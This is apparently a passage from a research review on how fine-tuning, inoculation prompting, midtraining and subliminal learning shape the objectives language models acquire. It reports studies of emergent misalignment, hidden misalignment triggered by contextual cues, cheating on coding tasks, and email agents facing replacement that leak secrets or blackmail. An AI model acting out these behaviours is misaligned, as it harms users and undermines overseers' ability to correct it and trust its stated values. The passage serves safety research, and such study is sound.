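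The right-leaning data moved the model to the right on most topics, including criminal justice and the environment, and the left-leaning data moved it to the left. Even its answers about holidays and food shifted. The results were similar when the model had to choose between two fixed answers, so they don't depend on the judge. Answers to questions with no political side, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious, barely changed.

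Fine-tuning on the balanced answers also moved the model to the right, so the effect of a data set depends on the model's starting point as well as on the content of the examples.

Some of the replies were extreme. The researchers asked eight open questions of the form "What do you think about [group]?", which don't invite an extreme reply. The model trained on right-leaning economics gave one 28% of the time, and the original model never did. In a separate test with more leading prompts, the researchers scored how extreme the replies were on a scale from 0 to 1:

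| Model | Prompts about hard-right views | Prompts about hard-left views |
|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-4.1 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Right-leaning economics | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Left-leaning economics | 0.17 | 0.37 |

The model trained on right-leaning answers became more extreme on both sets of prompts. A simple move to the right would not produce this result, unless the judge also counted extreme right-wing replies to the prompts about left-wing views. Graham and colleagues write on their poster that they don't know the mechanism, and that the models seem to adopt specific personas instead of becoming purely right-wing.

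Tone also affected the results. The shifts were smaller when the researchers rewrote the economics answers in the style of a typical chatbot. They also rewrote accurate answers about food safety in the voice of a wellness magazine, keeping the content the same. A model trained on these answers pushed back less against users with dangerous delusions than the original model did, scoring 0.58 compared with 0.74. A filter that checks only whether the training data are true would not have removed these answers.

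For comparison, the researchers put five of the training examples in the original model's prompt without changing its weights. Its answers shifted in the same direction as after fine-tuning, but much less. The model therefore already associated views on economics with views on other subjects. Fine-tuning strengthened this association, which the 200 examples could not have taught by themselves.

### Why the broad reading wins

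Betley, Cocola and colleagues explain the bird-name result in Bayesian terms. A modern assistant would be very unlikely to give only outdated names, so the data strongly favour some kind of 19th-century behaviour over none. But a model that imitates the 19th century only when asked about birds would give the same replies to the training prompts as one that does so everywhere, so the data don't change the relative odds of the two. The researchers suggest that the prior odds favour the broad behaviour because GPT-4.1 saw many texts by 19th-century speakers in pretraining, and none by people who write that way only when asked to name a bird. They present this as speculation, and testing it would require changing what the model learned before fine-tuning.

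A network has no explicit prior, but some solutions are easier for training to reach than others. Suppose that fine-tuning can make outdated names likelier through two internal features. One is active whenever the model writes in an old-fashioned way and has a strength of 1. The other is active only when it writes old-fashioned text about birds and has a strength of 0.2, because pretraining gave the model little use for it. The score of an outdated name then changes by

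$$\Delta=w_{\text{broad}}\times 1+w_{\text{narrow}}\times 0.2$$

Raising the score by 2 takes a weight of 2 on the broad feature alone or 10 on the narrow one alone. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the strength of its feature, so $w_{\text{narrow}}$ grows a fifth as fast as the broad feature's weight, and its contribution to the score is a twenty-fifth as large. The broad feature therefore accounts for about 96% of the change, and that part carries over to every other subject. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how training can favor the broad reading without any step that compares the two.

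In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (2026), Soligo and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning favors broad misalignment over narrow by training a model of each kind and comparing them. To get a model that gave bad advice only on the training subject, they added a penalty for changing its answers on other subjects. The resulting model shows that the network can represent the narrow solution, but ordinary fine-tuning still led to the broad one.

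They compared the two solutions on three measures:

- Loss is how well the solution fits the training examples. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* cites the finding that the broad solution consistently reached a lower loss, even though the training task was narrow.
- Efficiency is how good a fit the solution achieves for a given amount of change to the weights. Betley, Cocola and colleagues cite a related result for malicious medical advice, where narrow solutions needed a larger change for the same fit.
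- Stability is how well the solution survives small disturbances to the weights.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues conclude that the broad solution is much easier to achieve, as measured by efficiency and stability. In principle, the narrow and broad solutions fit the data equally well, so the lower loss reflects how easily this network can implement each one. The network's inductive bias therefore selected the broad solution.

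Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues looked for other solutions without adding a penalty. They fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice and varied how the learning rate rose and fell during training. They hoped to find a run that fitted the data at least as well as another but was clearly less misaligned on other subjects. They found no meaningful difference of this kind, and the largest gap between runs shrank as they added test questions. In most of their experiments across models and data sets, lower training loss went with more misalignment.

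The search covered one model, one data set and two families of schedules, and the researchers note that all the runs may have reached the same solution. This is compatible with Soligo and colleagues' result, since a search that changes only the learning rate could easily miss a narrow solution that needs an extra penalty.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues also tested whether they could predict the outcome before fine-tuning. They recorded the original model's internal activations as it processed each test question, and fitted a simple statistical model to predict from these activations how harmful the fine-tuned model's answers would be. On questions it had not been fitted to, the statistical model explained between 20% and 50% of the variation in harmfulness. The rest must depend partly on the fine-tuning data, because fine-tuning the original model on different harmful data sets led to noticeably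 different scores on the same questions.

### Adding ordinary examples

A developer could try to rule out the broad reading by adding examples of good behaviour. Dubiński and colleagues did this with recipes. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on a set in which 20% of the recipes were for fish dishes and contained a poisonous ingredient, while the other 80% were harmless and contained no fish. On the standard test questions, the model gave no misaligned answers. But when the researchers added a reference to the sea, it sometimes did:

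| Question | Ordinary version | Sea version |
|---|---|---|
| How to make a quick buck (in the maritime industry) | 0% | 4.3% |
| Choosing historical figures for a dinner party (with seafood) | 0% | 1.4% |
| Being bored on a road trip (or a fishing trip) | 0% | 8.7% |

The harmless recipes are evidence against "always cause harm", but the data still fit both "poison fish dishes" and "cause harm when the sea comes up". The model learned something closer to the second, which is narrower than full emergent misalignment but still much broader than necessary to fit the data. To rule out the second objective, the developers would need harmless examples about boats and fishing trips.

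The result was similar when the researchers mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. When 90% of the examples were insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4% of the standard questions, but the rate rose to 25.0% if the prompt told the model to format its answer as a Python string. With the same instruction, the rate was 22.3% when only 20% of the examples were insecure code. Training on insecure code first and then on 10,000 ordinary conversations also produced models that gave misaligned answers when the prompt resembled a coding task.

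GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on the educational control set also became misaligned when the test prompts contained cues from the training prompts. The harmless reason given in the training prompts therefore limited where the misalignment appeared but didn't prevent it.

### Inoculation prompting

The educational control changed the prompts but not the replies. Inoculation prompting turns this into a general method. The developer adds a prompt requesting the unwanted trait during training, then removes it before using the model. Wichers and colleagues used this method to make a model less likely to agree with mistaken users. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) studied a wider range of traits in a separate paper, also called *Inoculation Prompting*.

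In one simple experiment, researchers took short mathematics problems and rewrote all the answers in Spanish and in capital letters. GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on these answers also used Spanish and capitals in ordinary conversations. The researchers then added "You always speak in Spanish" to every training prompt, without changing the answers. When tested without that line, the model replied in English and still often used capitals. When the training prompts instead had a line about capitals, the model replied in Spanish and almost never used capitals. The habit the model learned from the same answers therefore depended on which one the training prompts already described.

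The method also worked on emergent misalignment. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on three data sets: insecure code, examples of gaming an evaluation, and unpopular tastes in art and music, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. Each data set made the model broadly misaligned, even though the unpopular tastes are not harmful in themselves. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts greatly reduced the misalignment in all three cases when the models were tested without that line. The models still learned their narrow tasks, including writing insecure code.

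Tan, Woodruff and colleagues think this happens because the added line makes the trait less surprising, which reduces the pressure to change the model in general. This is plausible because, under the loss formula, if a model gives a token a probability of $p$, training pushes up the token's score with a strength of $1-p$. Suppose the model would start a reply in Spanish only 1% of the time without the added line, but 90% of the time with it. The push is 0.99 in the first case and 0.1 in the second, so the inoculated examples push the model towards Spanish much less strongly.

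Two further tests support this explanation. The researchers compared a line describing the subtle errors in the code with a placebo of similar length and wording that didn't mention errors. Only the line about errors reduced emergent misalignment. They also taught a small model an invented association, that one named character writes in capitals and another in Spanish. A prompt that relied on this association worked as an inoculation only after the model had learned it.

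### Whether the trait is gone or only hidden

However, the model may still learn the trait but show it only when the prompt is present. Removing the prompt would then hide the trait without undoing what the model learned.

In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model on five sets of harmful advice, with an inoculating line about a malicious, evil assistant in the system prompt. The resulting models gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time on average with no system prompt, and 48.1% of the time when the line was restored.

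Less direct prompts are better evidence of hidden misalignment than repeating the original line, because a model told to be evil may simply be following instructions. Prompts about risky advice or unusual tips also raised the rate of misalignment. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues had already found that "You write secure code" could bring out misalignment in an inoculated model, although this line appears to ask for good behaviour. Dubiński and colleagues confirmed that even prompts with the opposite meaning can trigger it. They found less hidden misalignment when the model had generated the training answers itself or when the data included written reasoning, but some remained in both cases.

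Kwon and colleagues then tried to predict which prompts would bring the trait back. They measured how similar the model's internal state after reading a prompt was to its average state on the inoculated training examples. The rank correlation between this similarity and the rate of misalignment was 0.89 for the smaller model and 0.77 for a larger one, compared with 0.67 and 0.51 for a standard measure of similarity in meaning. For the habit of writing in capitals, similarity in meaning didn't help predict the behaviour, while the internal measure's correlations were 0.90 and 0.92. The researchers chose the network layer with the strongest correlation, which somewhat inflates the figures for the internal measure. They also stress that a correlation doesn't show that the similar state causes the behaviour.

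The objection is largely right about what the model has learned. But the change in ordinary conversations is still real, and the objection doesn't explain why the content of the prompt matters. If the trait could become tied to any fixed line, the placebo should have worked as well. The two explanations are also compatible, since training puts less pressure on the model to acquire the trait everywhere when the prompt already accounts for it. Under either explanation, a description of what the model pursues has to include the conditions under which it pursues it.

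*Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) tries to narrow those conditions by giving the inoculation prompt to only some of the training examples and neutral prompts to others. Averaged over six set-ups, the unwanted trait appeared less often under prompts that didn't ask for it, and the model kept more of the wanted trait. Using varied neutral prompts reduced the unwanted trait further. But the results were uneven, and in a set-up with a poetic style, a single neutral prompt gave worse results. The neutral prompts presumably help because they show the model situations in which it should behave normally, which uniform inoculation doesn't do.

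### How robust and how broad the effect is

Several researchers think the early reports made emergent misalignment look more robust or more mysterious than it is. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. The model became misaligned in the first stage, as expected. About 40 safe examples removed most of the misalignment in the second stage, and the model appeared to resist becoming misaligned again in the third.

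The model appeared to recover rapidly, but the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, the rapid recovery largely disappeared and the model could become misaligned again. They also failed to reproduce an earlier finding that the weights change direction abruptly when misalignment begins. They conclude that existing demonstrations may overestimate how robust the effect is, not that it is absent. Their clearest result, on recovery, weakens the claim that misalignment is easy to undo more than the claim that it occurs. Most of the evidence comes from one model and eight test questions.

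*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, by Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), disputes the usual explanation of emergent misalignment and argues that it is ordinary generalisation, which weakens with distance from the training data. The researchers ran 822 user prompts through models that had not yet been fine-tuned and measured how far each prompt's internal representation was from the average for the training prompts. They then fine-tuned the models and scored how harmful the replies were. Over 12 combinations of model and data set, the average rank correlation between distance and harm was −0.73, so more distant prompts tended to get less harmful replies. Before fine-tuning, the correlation was close to zero.

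These correlations are between averages over groups of up to 20 prompts. Averaging removes much of the noise, so predictions for single prompts would be less accurate. The researchers also report the best layer for each model, although the pattern held over many layers.

The format of the data also mattered. Li, Dai and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as computer code and insecure code as advice, keeping the content the same. In both cases, the advice version was more effective at causing misalignment than the code version, with an average difference of 52.5%. This would make sense if data had more effect when it resembled the test questions, most of which are ordinary chat questions.

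They also tested whether all emergently misaligned models share an internal direction of misalignment. In a model trained on bad medical advice, removing that model's own direction lowered the rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%. Removing the direction found in a model trained on insecure code raised the rate to 15.3%. The two models had therefore learned different internal features, although both counted as misaligned.

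Li, Dai and colleagues also reject the explanation that the models acquire an evil persona. When they instructed the original models to be evil, the harm in the replies was on average almost uncorrelated with distance (−0.08), compared with −0.75 for the fine-tuned models. This is good evidence against a complete switch to an evil character that behaves the same way everywhere, but weaker evidence against a persona that appears more strongly in some contexts than others. Dubiński and colleagues suggest something similar to the latter, that models learn "conditional personas".

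The political effects show a similar pattern. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* describes models fine-tuned on liberal or conservative conversations. The models' views shifted less on questions further in meaning from the training data. But the training still affected how they performed a separate task that tests for gender bias and doesn't ask for a political opinion.

In these results, distance from the training data predicts a fine-tuned model's misaligned answers better than a new effective objective of "harm the user" does. That objective predicts misaligned answers on all subjects, but most answers to questions far from the training data remain harmless. A prediction based on distance is also less like a goal, because it refers to what the model has seen rather than to an outcome the model brings about.

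### Rewarding good behaviour

If bad examples on one subject can make a model worse in general, training on good behaviour in one subject might make it better in general. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) tested this in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*. They used reinforcement learning, whereas the experiments above trained models to copy demonstrations.

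Jagadeesh and colleagues generated conversations that test 15 traits, including truthfulness, fairness, openness to correction and caution about irreversible harm. In one conversation, a user wants to make a cosmetic change to a fleet of warehouse robots within 50 minutes, and a good reply recommends the least risky option. Each conversation had its own criteria for scoring replies. These conversations made up 5% of the training data, and the other 95% was OpenAI's usual reinforcement learning data. A comparison model was trained on the usual data alone with the same amount of computation.

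The model trained with the additional conversations did better on 44 of 53 other tests, which covered topics including deception, cheating on tasks and mental health. The average gain was 9.1 percentage points. The gains were statistically significant on 30 tests and the declines on three.

To see how far the effect could spread, the researchers restricted the 5% to conversations about health. The resulting model improved on 17 of 19 tests. Its score for not cheating on impossible coding tasks, where the only way to pass is to cheat, rose from 0.136 to 0.400. Its score for avoiding deception in its written reasoning rose from 0.595 to 0.663. The gain on the questions that Betley, Tan and colleagues had used for emergent misalignment was too small to be statistically significant.

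In a control experiment, the researchers trained another model on the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and instruction-following. This model showed no significant improvement on any of ten representative tests, while the model rewarded for the beneficial traits improved significantly on seven. Since the prompts were the same, what the model learned depended on the reward. A claim that "the training data" determine the objective in reinforcement learning therefore has to count the scoring rule as part of the data.

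Some of the improvement might come from refusing more often. The model trained for beneficial traits refused 23.9% of the prompts in the alignment tests, compared with 13.2% for the comparison model. In everyday conversations, the rates were 2.7% and 1.5%. But on the prompts that both models answered, the model trained for beneficial traits still did better on 19 of 20 tests.

It is harder to say how much the tests differ from the training data in substance. A reward for honesty about medical evidence and a test of honesty about computer code cover different subjects but involve the same trait. Jagadeesh and colleagues think such shared traits probably explain the transfer. However, scores on different alignment tests were only weakly correlated across OpenAI's earlier models, at about 0.11 on average, so good behaviour doesn't seem to be a single trait.

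The researchers also fine-tuned the model on bad medical advice to see whether the improvement would last. Its medical answers got worse, but its score on general questions about alignment fell by only 0.07, compared with 0.46 for a model that had not been through reinforcement learning. The second model had also missed the ordinary training that made up 95% of the reinforcement learning, so the comparison doesn't show whether the beneficial traits or reinforcement learning in general protected the first model.

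## Experiments that change what the model learned before fine-tuning

Betley, Cocola and colleagues suggested that GPT-4.1, after fine-tuning on outdated bird names, imitated the 19th century on other topics too because of its pretraining texts. To test such an explanation, researchers need to keep the fine-tuning examples the same and change what the model learned before them. They can do this without repeating pretraining by adding midtraining, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning that often uses specially written documents.

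### Two reasons for liking the same cheese

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li and colleagues started with chat transcripts in which an assistant states preferences about cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie. These preferences are consistent with a general preference for affordable things, a general preference for American things, or opinions only about cheese.

The researchers wrote two model specs, which are documents that describe how a model should behave. Both specs contained the cheese preferences, but one gave affordability as the reason for them and the other gave support for America. The researchers turned each spec into a collection of documents and trained a copy of the Llama 3.1 8B base model on each collection. They then fine-tuned both copies on the same cheese transcripts.

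The pro-America collection has 6,400 documents, including product reviews, podcast transcripts and audit reports. They describe Llama as an assistant that judges a cheese by whether it represents American identity and supports American industry. In tests on subjects other than cheese, the model trained on the affordability documents consistently preferred cheaper items in areas such as art, transport and fashion. The model trained on the pro-America documents endorsed more pro-America positions on economic and cultural questions. These results are averages over four training seeds.

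Li and colleagues also tested models that were trained on the documents and to follow instructions, but not on the cheese transcripts. These models showed the values less strongly. Training on the transcripts therefore strengthened whichever value the documents had supplied, even though the transcripts favoured neither value.

Bayesian reasoning explains how this can happen. Suppose, using invented numbers, that after training on the affordability documents, the odds between "values affordability", "values America" and "ordinary assistant" are 10 to 1 to 100. If the cheese transcripts are 1,000 times more likely to come from a model with either value than from an ordinary assistant, the odds become 10,000 to 1,000 to 100. The probability of "values affordability" rises from 9% to 90%, while its odds against "values America" stay at 10 to 1. Ambiguous examples can therefore have a large effect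 that depends on what the model learned before them.

The cheese transcripts alone therefore did not fix the value, though the transcripts and the documents together may have.

### From cheese to an agent facing replacement

Li and colleagues then applied the method to a test in which a model works as a company's email agent, discovers that it may be replaced, and can prevent this by harmful means such as leaking company secrets. Their spec explained how a fear of being shut down can distort judgment. The fine-tuning data were short conversations without tools, so they were very unlike the test.

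| Training | Harmful actions, Qwen2.5-32B | Harmful actions, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither documents nor fine-tuning | 68% | 54% |
| Fine-tuning on conversations with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then fine-tuning | 5% | 7% |

Neither the documents alone nor fine-tuning alone came close to the result of combining them. With the documents, Qwen2.5-32B needed about one-fortieth as much fine-tuning data to perform comparably. But with as many as 80,000 examples, fine-tuning Qwen3-32B on written reasoning without the documents did about as well as the combined method, and both brought harmful actions close to zero. What a model learned before fine-tuning seems to matter most when fine-tuning data are scarce, though a test on which both methods score near zero can't show whether a difference remains.

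The content of the documents also mattered. When the spec listed only rules, Qwen2.5-32B reinterpreted its own safety rules to justify a harmful action in 20% of cases. Adding the reasons behind the rules reduced this rate to 2%, while adding more detailed rules reduced it to 12%.

Google DeepMind's *Synthetic Document Finetuning for Instilling Positive Traits* adapts the method to Gemini 3 Flash. The researchers followed the documents with chats in which, unlike in the cheese transcripts, the model directly displays the intended traits. They found these chats effective at instilling traits that held up in unfamiliar situations.

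### How little conflicting data it takes

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, measured a model's choice between two motives. They invented a world in which a model assigns trading runs to crews, either by following a charter, whose rules concern qualifications and fairness and never mention price, or by hiring the cheapest crew. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with 110 billion weights, on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers with one motive or the other. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 assignments for which both motives give the same answer.

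The tests used assignments for which the answers differ. In a second version of the experiment, the researchers replaced 164 of the fine-tuning examples (2%) with examples that favoured the opposite motive.

| Documents | Test | Ambiguous examples only | With 2% conflicting examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| About the charter | Follows the charter | 90% | 13% |
| About profit | Hires the cheapest crew | 92% | 46% |

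With purely ambiguous fine-tuning data, the documents almost entirely determined which objective the model pursued. Adding the 164 conflicting examples undid most of that effect for the charter and about half of it for profit. Baines and colleagues conclude that midtraining is brittle, which is a fair warning to developers, whose data always contain some mistakes. But the data in the second version were no longer ambiguous, because hiring the cheapest crew fitted every example, while following the charter fitted only 98%. An ideal Bayesian learner would also have revised its beliefs, probably after far fewer than 164 examples.

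More worryingly, the change didn't show up in conversation. The two models trained on charter documents knew the charter and endorsed it at roughly equal rates, but one followed it 90% of the time and the other 13%. A model's statements about its values can therefore be poor evidence of the objective it pursues.

The effect also depended on the fine-tuning method. Baines and colleagues trained another model, Gemma-4-26B-A4B, on the ambiguous assignments, using either supervised demonstrations or reinforcement learning. After supervised fine-tuning, the model that had been trained on charter documents followed the charter 34 percentage points more often than a control model. After reinforcement learning without written reasoning, the difference was 8 points. When the model that had been trained on charter documents reasoned in writing, it often considered the charter's rules, and sometimes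 quoted them, but still hired the cheapest crew.

Documents also did less for rules that the fine-tuning never demonstrated. In one experiment, the fine-tuning examples illustrated five of the charter's seven clauses. Training on documents about the charter raised compliance with the other two from 19% to 53% in GLM-4.5-Air and from 26% to 37% in a Gemma model with 27 billion weights. The gains shrank further when the documents gave general descriptions of those two clauses instead of worked examples. The cheese experiment may look more successful because a preference for cheap things carries over to fashion more naturally than one arbitrary rule carries over to another. Most conditions in the stress test had a single training run, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

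Even later training on unrelated material can weaken the effect of documents. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, found that the advantage from documents intended to teach a value disappeared after 5,000 examples of ordinary instruction tuning. The effect can also survive such training. GLM-4.5-Air went through about 100 million tokens of instruction tuning between the charter documents and the ambiguous assignments, and the documents still had an effect. The two studies used different documents and models, and it isn't clear which difference explains the results.

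### Pretraining on stories about AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, varied the pretraining data to test the idea of self-fulfilling misalignment. On this idea, a model may behave badly as an AI assistant because it was trained on so much text about AI systems behaving badly. They compared four models with 6.9 billion weights, each pretrained on about 500 billion tokens of web text and midtrained on another 50 billion. One model had ordinary data, and one had data from which a filter removed most discussion of AI. The other two had ordinary data plus about 1% of specially written documents, which showed AI systems in high-stakes situations choosing aligned actions for one model and misaligned actions for the other.

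The test had 4,174 questions, each with two possible actions. In one question, the model is designing its successor and must choose whether to make it faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own. The researchers had written documents to match 2,671 of the questions but not the other 1,503.

| Training data | Misaligned choices, questions with matching documents | Misaligned choices, other questions |
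|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

The fall from 45% to 9% is large, and the fall from 40% to 6% shows that it does not depend on documents about the same scenario. The evidence that added documents can increase misbehaviour is weaker. A model that picks at random chooses the misaligned action half the time, so 51% does not indicate a preference for misbehaviour, and the added documents made no difference on the unmatched questions. The filtering result supports the hypothesis better, because removing ordinary discussion of AI made the model choose aligned actions more often.

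All four models then went through the same SFT and the same preference training by the log-ratio method. When a system prompt asked for a helpful, harmless and honest assistant, the model with ordinary pretraining still chose the misaligned action on 34% of the matched questions, compared with 9% for the model trained on text about aligned AI. The model trained on text about misaligned AI also did better than the one with ordinary pretraining. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to target. If they are right, a document's effect depends on the training that follows as well as on its content.

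### Where OpenAI's results conflict with these

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports a test of the same documents on a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. The researchers trained one copy on 340 million tokens about aligned AI, another on the same amount about misaligned AI, and a third on neither. All three then received supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training.

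On the two-option questions, the copies still differed in the expected order after this training, but by less than Tice and colleagues had found. On chat tests, which included deception and compliance with OpenAI's own model spec, the copies trained on aligned and misaligned documents mostly scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the copy trained on neither. On agent tests, which included secret rule-breaking and cheating on impossible coding tasks, the three copies' average scores did not differ significantly.

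| | Tice and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 6.9 billion weights, pretrained for the study | About the size of o4-mini |
| When it read the documents | Throughout pretraining and midtraining, or only late | After pretraining |
| Later training | SFT and preference training, with safety examples | SFT and reinforcement learning on reasoning, without safety examples |
| Tests | Two-option questions | The same questions, plus chat and agent tests |

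OpenAI concludes that the effects tend to disappear after reasoning training, but its own results on the shared questions don't fully support this. The two studies agree on the direction of the effect on those questions. They seem to disagree about the copy trained on documents about misaligned AI, which scored worse than the baseline at OpenAI and better in the main experiment of Tice and colleagues. But OpenAI added the documents late in training, and Tice and colleagues also found lasting increases in misalignment with some later insertions. In OpenAI's chat tests, documents about misaligned AI led to better behaviour than no documents, which fits the main experiment of Tice and colleagues.

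The more serious conflict is with the results on agents facing replacement. Li and colleagues reduced harmful actions from 68% to 5%, while OpenAI found no overall benefit for agents. Differences in design may explain this. OpenAI's documents were stories about AI systems in general, and the later training didn't demonstrate the behaviour they described. Li and colleagues used documents that explained values for the model itself, then demonstrated those values in fine-tuning. Without that fine-tuning, their documents also left the rate of harmful actions far above 5%. OpenAI's copy with aligned documents also did better than the copy with misaligned ones on a blackmail scenario from the same earlier study as Li and colleagues' test.

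Researchers still disagree about whether documents paired with matching demonstrations would keep their effect through extensive reinforcement learning on reasoning. Baines and colleagues' reinforcement learning results give some reason to doubt that they would. Geodesic Research, the organisation behind the pretraining study, now accepts that alignment pretraining is not a universal solution for models that go through production training.

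### A preference hidden in numbers

In all these experiments, the documents describe the behaviour that the model later shows. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found in *Subliminal Learning* that a model can also pick up a preference from data that don't mention it. In the main experiment, as described in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026), a "teacher" model instructed to love owls writes sequences of numbers, and a filter removes any reference to the preference. A "student" model fine-tuned on the numbers then also prefers owls. Cloud and colleagues found that this worked when teacher and student started from the same weights and largely failed otherwise.

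The reason for the dependence on starting weights is a short argument about gradients. Let $f_\theta(x)$ be the outputs of a network with weights $\theta$ on an input $x$. Teacher and student both start at $\theta_0$, and learning the preference moves the teacher by a small amount $\Delta$. Write $J(x)$ for the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights at $\theta_0$. The teacher's outputs have then changed by about $J(x)\Delta$. If the student takes one gradient step, with learning rate $\eta$, to reduce half the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, its weights change by

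$$\delta=\eta\,\mathbb{E}_x\!\left[J(x)^{\top}J(x)\right]\Delta$$

The overlap between this change and the teacher's is

$$\Delta^{\top}\delta=\eta\,\mathbb{E}_x\,\lVert J(x)\Delta\rVert^2\;\ge\;0$$

The student's first step therefore never moves it away from the teacher, whatever the inputs are about. If the teacher's change was a small gradient step towards loving owls, the student's first step also moves it towards loving owls, unless the teacher's change had no effect on the outputs the student copies.

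A network with two weights, $a$ and $b$, shows why the starting point matters. Suppose its preference for owls is $a$ and its output is the number $a+2b$. Training the teacher to prefer owls raises $a$ by 1, which also raises its output by 1. A student that starts from the same network and is trained by gradient descent to match the new output raises $a$ by 0.2 and $b$ by 0.4, so its preference for owls increases slightly. If the student's output is instead $-a+2b$, matching the same increase lowers $a$ by 0.2 and raises $b$ by 0.4, so its preference for owls decreases. In a real network, the effect of changing a weight depends on the current weights, so different starting weights can have the same effect as the minus sign here.

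The argument covers only a small first step and, as *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) explains, doesn't guarantee that later steps stay aligned once the teacher has moved far from the starting point. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) examined the later steps in a small image classifier with one output for each of the ten digits and three extra outputs with no meaning. The teacher learned to recognise handwritten digits through the ten digit outputs. The student started from the teacher's initial weights and learned only to match the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise. It then recognised 55% of handwritten digits, compared with 10% for guessing.

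About 78% of the student's steps pointed slightly in the direction that improves digit recognition. The average cosine was less than 0.01, where 1 means the same direction. When Kitkana and Arora removed this component from each step, the student's accuracy fell to 10%, but it matched the teacher's extra outputs just as well as before. The students trained with and without this change had the same starting weights, trained on the same kind of data and reached practically the same loss, but only one could read digits, because their weights were updated by different rules.

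### Whether the starting weights have to match

Several explanations of subliminal learning in language models treat a shared starting point as essential. Blank and colleagues found that the instruction given to the teacher shifts its internal activations in a roughly constant direction, and that fine-tuning on the numbers gives the student a similar shift. Undoing the student's shift removed more than half of its new preference. They argue that the preference doesn't pass between different models because those models represent the same concept differently. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) also concludes that shared starting weights are required, because teacher and student must connect preferences to numbers in the same way.

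Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, show that this requirement is too strict. They used small Pythia models, for which they could vary the starting weights and the order of the pretraining data separately. They had to retrain some of the models themselves, after discovering that released versions with supposedly different starting weights did not actually differ in them. For each combination, they counted the runs in which a student's preference for the teacher's favourite animal exceeded that of every control student. They also measured how far these successful students rose above their matched controls:

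| What teacher and student share | Successful runs | Median increase in successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights and data order | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights only | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order only | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

Some transfer occurred in every row, and statistical tests ruled out chance. Transfer in these models therefore doesn't require shared starting weights, but sharing them makes the effect much larger. Data order also matters a lot, since shuffling the same pretraining text reduced the median from 35.3 points to 6.0. In the OLMo family, however, sharing starting weights but not the corpus produced no more transfer than sharing neither.

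Part of the signal is how often a teacher's sequences start with each number. Tang and colleagues measured those frequencies and drew new numbers at random to match them. In Pythia models, these random numbers retained 40% to 92% of the transfer. For a preference for elephants in OLMo models, they retained 5% to 36%. A student can learn that some numbers are more common without having the teacher's exact weights, which may help explain why some of the preference passes between different models.

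Fine-tuning settings can also determine whether the student acquires the preference. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small added matrices, whose size is set by the rank. In Qwen2.5-7B, a preference for eagles passed to the student strongly at rank 64 and weakly at rank 8, but not when the researchers trained all the weights. Blank and colleagues found that the transfer also required an optimiser that adjusts the step size for each weight. However, Tang and colleagues produced the transfer in a Pythia model by training all the weights with plain gradient descent, so neither LoRA nor such an optimiser is necessary in every model.

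Even a successful transfer may apply only in some contexts. In one of Nief and colleagues' experiments, a student fine-tuned with Qwen's usual system prompt mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers about favourite animals when that prompt was present, but in 12.9% without a system prompt. "The student loves wolves" is therefore an incomplete description of what it learned. The pattern is similar to the misalignment that returns when a prompt resembles the training examples.

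### Equal pretraining loss and flat minima

Researchers knew before these experiments that pretraining loss doesn't determine what a model can do afterwards. In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2023) trained language models until their pretraining loss was close to the lowest possible value. Models with the same loss performed differently on later tasks, depending on how long training continued after the loss had levelled off, the size of the model and the training algorithm.

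Liu and colleagues explain this by the shape of the loss around a solution. A solution lies in a flat minimum if small changes to the weights barely raise the loss, and in a sharp one if they raise it a lot. Suppose random noise with variance $\sigma^2$ disturbs every weight independently. Near a minimum, the average loss then rises by about

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}(H)$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss and its trace, $\mathrm{tr}(H)$, measures sharpness. Ordinary training is noisy because each step uses only a small batch of examples. Among solutions with the same loss, this noise tends to push the weights towards flatter ones. Liu and colleagues proved this under simplifying assumptions and found that flatter models did better on later tasks.

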